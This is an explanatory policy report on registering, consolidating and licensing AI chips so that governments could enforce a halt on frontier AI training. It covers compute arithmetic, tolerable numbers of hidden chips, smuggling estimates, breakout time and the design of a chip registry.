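# Registering and consolidating AI chips so that a future halt can be enforced

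## Why a halt on AI development depends on knowing where the chips are

A halt on AI development is an enforced stop to the training of more capable AI models. One government could order it domestically, or several could agree to it, and people might continue to use existing models. Plans to enforce a halt usually rely on controlling AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run these models. Before any halt, governments would register the chips, move them into a limited number of monitored data centers, and license the largest installations on terms that allow inspection and suspension. Standby controls are measures like these that a government keeps ready in case it orders a halt.

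If a government ordered all frontier training, meaning work on the most capable models, to stop by tomorrow morning, its officials would need to know where the chips are, who can switch them off and whose work is running on them. The company that can switch the chips off is often not the one using them. Much of the public evidence on who owns and uses chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

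Serving the order on only the best-known developers would also not be enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably does work that a halt could leave alone, such as choosing what appears in an Instagram feed or running freely downloadable models. But officials can safely leave a site alone only if they know what its chips are being used for.

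### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series as examples. A cluster is a set of these chips connected closely enough to work on one task. Epoch AI counts one or more neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as a single AI data center, whether or not a network joins them. Its rule of thumb for "neighboring" is within 10 kilometers. One data center can therefore hold several clusters, so a rule about clusters may cover different hardware from a rule about data centers.

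Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The sales figures behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* imply about 0.3 for Nvidia's older A100 and 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. The unit is based on chips' specifications rather than their measured performance, and it is a poorer guide to running models than to training them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point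 out in *The Epoch Brief* that performance at running models can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

A single arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If 100,000 of them run at a third of that peak for 90 days, they perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would take 900 days. Because clusters of different sizes can reach the same total, anyone who writes a rule has to decide whether it limits total computation or cluster size.

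In training, chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, though a service with a billion users still needs a great many chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Its earlier work suggests that most of the research and training half, at least in 2024, went to experiments rather than final training runs.

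The same chips can train AI models and run existing services, so a government that wants to stop only the training cannot just cut power to all of them. It has to know what each chip is being used for and decide whether the halt covers experiments.

### Why enforcement starts from chips

Progress in AI also depends on better algorithms and the people who devise them, and a government could try to control those instead. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* compares these options. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. The supplement describes its ideas as a first draft by people who are not experts in international law. It puts the number of people with the skills to improve AI algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands if one counts staff at the top companies, but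 adds that a cautious estimate could be far higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. In its view, a ban on publishing certain research would deter nearly all of these people. The ban would not deter everyone, though, and anyone can copy a published algorithm for free.

Chips are much easier to find. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and draws about as much power as an average American home. A data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, gives off a distinctive heat signature, and usually needs large overhead transmission lines. Putting the data center underground would hide only some of these signs. The supplement gives the example of Cheyenne Mountain, the Colorado bunker that houses the North American air defense command, where diesel generators could probably power around 10,000 advanced chips. By the supplement's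 rough estimate, a long training run there would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would require 20 trucks a day.

The supplement predicts that a search for large data centers would by itself find most high-end AI chips. Epoch AI has in effect been running a small version of that search. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then estimates their size from the images, building permits and company disclosures. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, which left more than half outside the best public map. Epoch AI has no power to demand answers, so a government could surely do better within its own borders.

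The case for starting with chips depends on a condition stated in the supplement, which is that detection looks feasible as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. Developers keep making their largest runs bigger, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for any given level of capability. In 2027, a record-breaking run may be easy to see from orbit, while a run that only matches the most capable models of 2025 may be easy to miss. How worrying that is depends on whether a halt is meant to stop new records or to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability.

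### Where the chips come from

The other reason to focus on chips is that so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon design the chips that provide much of the rest. One firm in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all of these chips for them.

TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that advanced chips require. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. In 2026 the supply of this memory was the main limit on how many chips the industry could finish, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates future chip production from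 projected memory shipments alone.

A government that wants to count new chips needs the records of only a handful of firms, mostly in the United States and allied countries. The supplement predicts that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to build a rival supply chain. Huawei, however, designs its own Ascend chips and sells them mostly in China, where a registry that relies on American and allied suppliers would not cover them. So far, Huawei's computing power is modest. Epoch AI estimates that its data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

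Control over the supply chain does nothing, however, about chips that have already left it.

### How many chips there are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, or roughly twice that with the servers and buildings around them. By May, the group's estimate for the end of 2025 had reached about 20 million. About 16 million of these were in use at the end of the year if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if it takes six. Plans for a halt should probably use the 20 million figure, because owners could still install the chips they have in storage.

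The stock roughly tripled during 2025. In the newest figures, from November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. They give no new total, but it can be roughly estimated. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, the industry added about 13 million that year. At 2.5 times that rate, it would add some 33 million in 2026, for a total above 50 million by the end of the year. If this extrapolation is anywhere near right, the chips sold in 2026 have more computing power than all the AI chips sold before them.

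These estimates come mostly from sales, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* acknowledges their limits. The ranges typically span a factor of two. The count covers five chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. More importantly for a halt, Epoch AI cannot tell from sales figures where a particular chip is now. It can say with some confidence that five companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, and that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

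Customs records do not fill the gap. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, but the mismatch does not prove it. In the industry newsletter article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. For comparison, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws about 1.25 gigawatts.

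### Registry, consolidation and license

Three easily confused kinds of measure could close these gaps. A chip registry records which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Consolidation restricts where chips may be kept. A cluster license sets conditions on how the operator may use them.

Colossus 1, an older xAI data center in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, all of which Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent. If a halt were ordered, officials could immediately use a registry to look up the number and type of chips at the site, their owner, and the tenant if the rules require owners to report tenants. But the registry would not stop xAI from moving the chips. The company could truck a third of them to a warehouse in another state without breaking any rule, as long as it reported the move. If it didn't, the record would stay wrong until someone inspected the site.

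Under consolidation, Colossus 1 would become a monitored site. xAI would still own the chips but could send them only to another monitored site, and an outside authority could count them and notice if any were missing. Officials would have fewer sites to visit and more reason to trust their list of where the chips are. They would still have no say over what Anthropic runs in the building.

xAI would need a license before operating a cluster of this size. To get one, it would have to admit inspectors and accept a suspension clause requiring it to stop specified work when lawfully ordered. An order could then stop training without shutting down the chips used to answer customers' questions. xAI would have to write matching terms into its contract with Anthropic, since the work to be stopped is Anthropic's.

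None of these measures does much alone. Licensing binds only the operators who apply, and without a registry nobody would notice those who don't. A registry without licensing might show officials where the chips are but leave their authority to act on that information open to immediate challenge in court.

### From compute governance to an off switch

The idea of governing AI through hardware is older than the proposals for a halt. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might verify that nobody had used large numbers of chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Under his scheme, chips would log their work and monitors would track the chip supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, argued more generally that computing power is a good way to govern AI because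 governments can detect it, count it and deny it to people, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Both papers were about how to enforce rules on AI, whatever those rules might be.

Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of superintelligent AI built with present methods. They define a "Halt" as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, and an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world carry out a Halt on demand. They want both, but argue that the Off Switch should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a Halt. Much of its design was still open when they wrote. Their research questions include which computing power governments would need to monitor once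 a Halt began, and how.

By 2026 the discussion had reached employees of AI companies, some of whom wrote a letter on pacing AI. Lawmakers in Washington had a different reason to track chips. Nanos and colleagues describe a new US export rule, further bills on the way and a Congress worried about smuggling to China. Lawmakers worried about smuggling may have no interest in a halt, but they too need to know where a chip goes after its first sale.

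## How much computing power can be left outside the system

No registry will list every AI chip, and inspectors will not visit every building that holds some. A government preparing for a halt therefore has to decide how much unaccounted compute (computing power that no registry or monitored site covers) it can tolerate. It should decide this before it builds anything, because the limit determines how thorough registration and inspection must be. If a halt would still work with 100,000 chips missing, officials can concentrate on large data centers, but if 1,000 missing chips would defeat it, they will also have to search small sites such as university basements.

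### Training time on a given number of chips

Rearranging the formula for the size of a training run gives the time it takes:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved)

At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10^18 FLOP per second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known in late 2025, would take them 5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 16 years. Half the peak is optimistic for most operators, so it is a cautious assumption for an official estimating what an evader could do.

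Developers have probably exceeded that size by a wide margin since then, though they seldom publish the figures. Epoch AI projects a run on 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, which gives a rough upper figure. Running at half their peak speed for 90 days, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 40 times the earlier size.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time for 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
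|---|---|---|
| 16 | 990 years | 40,000 years |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 630 years |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 63 years |
| 225,000 | 26 days | 2.8 years |

A group with 1,000 chips could not repeat a leading training run of 2025 during any plausible halt, nor finish one about 40 times larger. With 10,000 chips, it could repeat the 2025 run in 19 months, but the larger run would take roughly 60 years. A government that only wants to prevent runs of record size can therefore tolerate about 40 times as many missing chips as one that wants to keep everyone below the 2025 level.

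The second aim also gets harder the longer a government waits. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many more teams would have the experience to repeat such a training run in secret.

With today's algorithms, the real times would be longer than those in the table. Sixteen chips do not have enough memory to train a frontier model, and some chips break down during a long run. An outsider might also have to repeat many of the experiments that came before the final run.

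### Why MIRI draws the line at 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Barnett and Scher's paper, has proposed a very low limit of 16 H100-equivalents at any unmonitored site. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The limit is part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that advances toward superintelligence.

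The limit on unmonitored chips follows from the caps on training. Anyone could carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need oversight, and the agreement would forbid anything larger. Running at half their peak performance, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in about two years. The owner of an unmonitored set of this size could therefore evade oversight of a mid-sized run fairly easily, but would have to run the chips continuously for about two years to reach the forbidden range. MIRI considers that impractical enough to leave such sets unmonitored.

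Practical considerations also support a limit of about 16 H100s. Very few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old gaming consoles. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. MIRI expects clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. It is unsure about 1,000 and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. Even a limit of 16 is therefore ambitious, but MIRI allows that it may have to fall to 8.

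One critic in an online discussion of the proposal thought a limit of 16 chips was much too low. The critic calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far longer than any ban would last. Since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the critic saw no reason to forbid them so thoroughly. They thought a limit of 64 chips would be enough, because such a run would still take about 50 years even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

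MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from the cap. The critic wanted to keep people from reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while MIRI wanted to keep them from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less. MIRI also pointed out that the critic had used the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and that 8-bit training is about twice as fast. With that correction, the critic's method gives 32 chips.

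In another reply, a critic questioned the allowance for better algorithms, because algorithms have improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years. Recent progress makes this objection much stronger. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, algorithms would improve tenfold in about 27 months.

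By the same arithmetic, the choice between 16 and 64 chips looks less important. If algorithms keep improving at that pace and memory is not a constraint, 16 chips training for a year could match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run after about six and a half years of progress, and 64 chips could do so after a little over five. The higher limit therefore shortens the delay by 16 months. The success of the research ban matters far more, because without it even the 16-chip limit would fail within a decade.

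MIRI expects that its limits on training runs and cluster size will eventually need to change. Under its proposal, a technical body could change them immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would stay in force for 30 days unless the agreement's governing council objected.

### From one cluster to the world's stock

A limit on each site does not cap the total. If 1,000 people each lawfully kept 16 chips, 16,000 chips would be outside the monitored sites. MIRI's draft asks governments only to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of chips outside clusters, because MIRI expects few of these to remain once officials have cataloged the clusters.

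The best-known target for the total comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its recommended course, called Plan A, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, and each moves nearly all its AI chips into data centers that the other can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, reports the forecasters' estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips by locating large data centers and following customer records. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a stricter figure from the plan, 99.99% confidence that officials have verified 99.9% of the computing power. The two figures may describe different stages of the work.

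If the world has 15 million H100-equivalents, a system that covers 98.5% of them leaves out 225,000, enough to repeat a leading 2025 training run in 26 days. At $30,000 each, they would cost $6.75 billion. The most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth about $7 billion and drew some 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

The stock has also grown since then. It was an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 300,000. A rough extrapolation for the end of 2026 is 50 million, and 1.5% of that is 750,000. If suppliers register every new chip from some date on, the percentage covered rises even if none of the missing chips are found. A government would do better to state its requirement as a number of H100-equivalents than as a percentage.

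It also matters whose chips are missing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China could each be confident of seeing 98.5% of the other's chips. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world total, but the figures fit together if the missing 1.5% is a share of China's stock alone. *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections made for a scenario about Europe, projects that China will host about 15% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. That share of 200 million would be 30 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of 30 million is 450,000.

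Recent smuggling gives some reason to doubt the 98.5% figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle figure is around 3% of the world's stock at the time, which is twice the remainder that Plan A allows for, and roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Many of these chips may sit in large data centers that the Chinese government could readily list. But American officials could not find them from American sales records, and would have to trust China's list or check it themselves.

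Public data are also weakest where the two governments would most need them. In early 2025, Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's total by computing power and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Governments can achieve higher coverage, but nobody has shown in practice that they can reach 98.5%.

### When scattered chips add up

The danger from 225,000 missing chips depends partly on whether they can work together. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly. The links inside a cluster are very fast, but those between distant sites are far slower, so chips spread across sites may spend much of their time waiting. The slowdown is worst for consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that delays and limited memory make a collection of small chips far less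 useful than their combined speed suggests, so a registry can probably ignore laptops and phones.

For real AI chips, the penalty for splitting training across sites is shrinking. In tests on models with billions of weights, newer training methods have reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between sites. Several modest data centers may increasingly be able to do the work of one large one, which is one reason to track the chips themselves instead of relying on a search for large secret buildings.

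Some AI work runs almost as well on scattered chips as on chips housed together. A team can run separate experiments, or separate copies of a finished model, on small groups of chips with no fast link between them. Experiments use much of a developer's computing power, so scattered chips could help a hidden project substantially even if they were never used together to train one large model.

The risk from chips left outside the system also depends on whether one organization controls them. Fourteen thousand unrelated owners with 16 chips each would find it hard to combine them into one project without somebody noticing, but a government that kept back the same total could use them all for one purpose. It therefore seems prudent to count all the chips that a single organization could command, and to assume that spreading them across distant sites would make them only slightly less useful.

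### How better algorithms shrink the allowance

Carlsmith uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues to work out how long a paused leader would stay ahead of someone who kept going. Each time algorithms halve the computing power needed, an outsider can make do with half as many chips. The time to catch up is therefore:

catch-up time = halving time × log2(leader's computing power ÷ outsider's computing power)

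An outsider with 10% of the leader's computing power needs about 3.3 halvings, which take a little over two years at eight months each. With 1% it needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

These results depend on the halving time, for which Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months. Their estimate predates much of the help that AI systems now give to researchers. Carlsmith notes that such automation could speed up progress, while a halt could slow it by leaving fewer people to work on algorithms and fewer chips for experiments. The table repeats the calculation for several rates of progress.

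| Computing needs halve every | Basis | Catch-up with 10% | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Twice the central 2024 pace, as an illustration | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | Fast end of the 2024 range | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | Central 2024 estimate | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | Slow end of the 2024 range | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 16 months | Half the central pace, under restrictions | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
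| 36 months | Tenfold improvement in a decade | 10 years | 20 years |

The last two rows come from the debate over Plan A, which would slow work on algorithms through regulation and by making all AI research public, so that companies gain less from a discovery. One commenter doubted that the agencies in charge could do more than halve the pace, because they would be small, slow and distracted by other complaints. One of the plan's authors replied with an imagined case in which the world has dismantled its chip industry and a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs improves its algorithms between 10- and 100-fold during the 2030s. At 10-fold, the computing power needed for a given result halves every 36 months, and at 100-fold it halves every 18.

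Astral Codex Ten reports the forecasters' calculation that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One commenter was baffled that a covert project would need until about 2044, since in the version of the scenario without a deal, the leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence when the halt would begin. The AI Futures Project answered that the companies would have about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research and the covert project 500,000. However, if algorithms improved at the central 2024 pace, even that 200-fold gap would close in about five years. The longer estimate probably depends on algorithms improving much more slowly than they have in recent years.

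This calculation should use the leading developer's computing power rather than the world's total, because the outsider only has to catch up with that developer. The top five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or under 10% each on average. An outsider with 1.5% of the world's total would therefore have at least 15% of what the average top-five developer had, and would catch up in less than two years at the 2024 pace. Using the world's total would give four years instead.

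Carlsmith concludes that if a large coalition tightened its limits on computing power as algorithms improved, it could probably be confident for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He doubts that halts lasting decades would work. Some commenters on Plan A are more pessimistic, because an efficient new algorithm could spread around the world within a day of being published. Others expect most algorithmic progress to depend on experiments that use a lot of computing power, in which case controlling the chips would slow that progress too. A better registry would not resolve this disagreement about how AI research works.

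Some commenters proposed destroying much of the world's chip stock and the factories that could replace it, so that a race could not resume for 10 or 20 years if the agreement collapsed. Plan A's side replied that 100,000 hidden GPUs provide little advantage while everyone else has hundreds of millions, but might provide a large one if everyone else has given theirs up. The amount of computing power that can be tolerated outside the system may therefore be smaller under a stricter halt.

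### Countries outside an agreement

Chips could also stay outside the system without anyone cheating, because a country that never joined an agreement could keep its chips openly. *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of the decade the United States will host roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, which leaves 15% elsewhere, including 3–5% in Europe. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore leave out ten times the share that Plan A allows for.

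These countries are unlikely to pool their chips, and American companies operate some of the data centers abroad. Still, MIRI thinks it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips joins. It expects most of them to join because they depend on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer countries pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions.

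MIRI's plan for countries with few chips is to keep them from getting many more. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control the supply chain, so outsiders could get few new chips, and their old ones would gradually wear out. Members would also check that nobody abroad was renting the coalition's chips for forbidden work.

People and ideas are harder to contain. Even a few leading researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement could make a real difference there. MIRI would bar citizens and companies of member states from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer fields. It admits that algorithmic progress abroad could in principle cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

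MIRI's historical examples are only partly reassuring. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. If sanctions fail to stop an AI project, MIRI proposes cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware as a last resort, which is closer to how other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. A coalition willing to go that far could tolerate more chips abroad, but it would also run a greater risk of war.

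### Breakout time

Another way to set a limit is by breakout time, a measure from nuclear diplomacy. It is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it dropped all restraint. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more, so that other governments could notice and respond. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded group would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones.

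A halt that uses this measure needs no fixed end date. It works as long as officials could find and stop a hidden project before it succeeded. One proposal from September 2026 recommends aiming to make such a project take two to three years, partly because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. If the true time were only a third of the estimate, governments would still have around a year to act.

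Breakout time depends on the capability of the permitted models as well as the number of chips outside the system. A group that starts from a better model has less left to do and can use the model to speed up its research. Under the September proposal, a government could lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips or by ordering developers to delete their most capable models. A halt that left a more advanced model in use might need to allow half as many chips to keep the same breakout time. Uranium is simpler because having half the material for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the rest.

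Breakout time also shortens as algorithms improve. At the start of a halt, about 16,000 H100-equivalents would need a year to repeat a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. If computing needs halved every eight months, 2,000 chips would be enough two years later. If they halved every 36 months, it would still take about 10,000. Officials would therefore need a way to lower the limit during a halt, and a registry detailed enough to show which chips to collect next.

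The deal with Iran also shows that a well-chosen limit is not enough to keep an agreement in force. Astral Codex Ten notes that the deal lasted barely two years, and describes political collapse as the greatest danger in a long halt, ahead of hidden chips.

### Coverage needed for halts of different lengths

The table below combines the training-time calculation with algorithmic progress. Each cell gives roughly how many H100-equivalents could stay outside the system without enabling one group to complete the given training run before the halt ended. The percentage is the share of the world's stock that officials would have to cover, assuming a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents.

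| Length of halt | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, needs halve every 8 months | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, needs halve every 36 months | 2 × 10^28 FLOP, needs halve every 8 months | 2 × 10^28 FLOP, needs halve every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 32,000 (99.94%) | 32,000 (99.94%) | 1.3 million (97.5%) | 1.3 million (97.5%) |
| 2 years | 5,600 (99.99%) | 13,000 (99.97%) | 220,000 (99.6%) | 500,000 (99.0%) |
| 10 years | 1 (effectively 100%) | 2,000 (99.996%) | 55 (99.9999%) | 79,000 (99.8%) |

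The calculation assumes that one group controls all the missing chips, loses no efficiency by having them scattered, and uses them at half their peak performance. The group does a single run, ending on the last day of the halt. In the six-month halt, the run starts on the first day, so later improvements in algorithms make no difference. In the longer halts, it lasts one year and uses the best algorithms available when it begins. The calculation also assumes that suppliers register every chip they make after the halt starts.

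Chip controls alone cannot sustain a ten-year halt if algorithms keep improving at the 2024 pace. The cells for that case allow only one chip or 55 chips outside the system, which is too few to train a frontier model, and no government could find all the others. With much slower progress, officials would still have to find all but 79,000 chips to sustain a ten-year halt, even if they wanted to prevent only the larger run.

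At 98.5% coverage, 750,000 chips would remain outside the system. This coverage would prevent anyone from completing the larger run during a six-month halt, but it would fail in every other case in the table. Plan A projects that the same coverage would be enough for more than a decade, because it considers one country's hidden chips and aims to prevent superintelligence, which it assumes would take far more work than a single large run.

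The table also assumes that nobody discovers the hidden project. If officials were sure to find any such run within three months of its start, they could tolerate roughly two to three times as many missing chips in the longer halts.

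## Registering chips as they are made and sold

A government cannot keep unaccounted-for computing power below any limit if new chips leave the factory without a record. New chips are also the easiest to register, because a few companies handle almost all of them at the start. No US law yet requires those companies to register the chips, though Congress is close to passing a law to track exported chips.

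*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written by the research group Convergence Analysis before the 2024 US election, proposes a national registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would run it. A separate proposal would make an international non-profit body the registrar. Both would begin with the maker registering each chip and later owners reporting each transfer.

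### A chip's record from factory to scrap

A full registry would add an entry at each step in a chip's supply chain. For example, TSMC might manufacture a chip that Nvidia designed, a server maker might build it into a machine, and a cloud company in Malaysia might buy the machine and rent it out.

| Event | Who reports | What the entry adds | What would expose a false or missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
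| Manufacture | Chip designer; the factory files its own count | Identifier, model, rated speed, date | The factory's count, or shipments of high-bandwidth memory, imply more chips than the registry holds |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | New owner, the people who control it, destination | Only one side confirms |
| Installation | Data center operator | Building, server, cluster | Inspectors find missing or extra chips |
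| Rental | Owner | Tenant, number of chips, start and end dates | The tenant's declaration differs from the owner's |
| Relocation | Operators at both ends | Departure and arrival | The chip leaves one site and never reaches the other |
| Repair | Operator and repairer | Fault, identifier of any replacement | The repairer cannot produce the faulty chip |
| Destruction | Owner and recycler | Method, date, witness | The chip's identifier turns up again |

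A chip's identifier has to stay with it from manufacture through every sale. Most chipmakers already give their products serial numbers, but anyone can copy a number onto another chip. A secret key inside the chip is harder to copy. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key that the maker filed at manufacture. The number changes each time, so replaying an old answer does not work. A separate security component costs less than a dollar, compared with more than $40,000 for an AI chip, but designers would have to build it into the same piece of silicon so that owners could not swap it out. The non-profit proposal would start with ordinary serial numbers rather than wait for better identifiers.

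Both parties to a sale have to confirm it, because an owner who wanted to hide a chip could otherwise claim to have sold it. The non-profit proposal suggests a deadline of about a week for confirming. The registry would check each company's identity once, when the company opened an account, and ask who ultimately controls it. This would make it harder to buy chips through a shell company. For small purchases, the register could keep only the retailer's order number, in case investigators needed to follow them up.

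A registry has to record chips when they are made, because one that starts at the first sale would miss many chips that are never sold. Convergence Analysis thought enforcement would be simple because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies. That is true for chips that are sold, but most other designers keep their chips and sell access to them over the cloud.

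Rentals matter more for a halt than for most other uses of a registry, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Rentals are also awkward to record, because cloud companies rent chips by the hour. Under the non-profit proposal, the cloud company's systems would automatically log each rental on the tenant's account, again within about a week. That is too slow for an official serving a halt order, who needs to know who is using the chips in a building at that moment, so cloud companies would have to be able to identify current users on request.

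An obvious way to hide chips is to report falsely that they were sent for repair or destroyed. An operator with 100,000 H100s could hide 5,000 of them by claiming that 5% had failed and been scrapped. A two-year halt that aimed to prevent a repeat of the largest training runs of 2025 could tolerate 5,600 hidden H100s if algorithms kept improving at the 2024 pace. Scrapping a large batch of failed chips therefore needs a witness, or a recycler who answers to the registry rather than the owner.

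Random checks can catch entries for chips that are not at their recorded locations. If 1% of entries are false, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are false, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that inspectors can see the actual chips and that owners cannot predict which ones they will ask for. Sampling from the register cannot find chips that were never entered, and the best check for those is the factory's count.

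The non-profit proposal adds a financial incentive. The chipmaker would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, and the registry would return it to whoever owned the chip in five yearly installments. On a $30,000 chip, the deposit would be $1,500, or $300 a year. Losing that much would hardly deter someone determined to hide the chip. The deposit is more useful for detection, since officials would know to visit any owner who failed to collect an installment.

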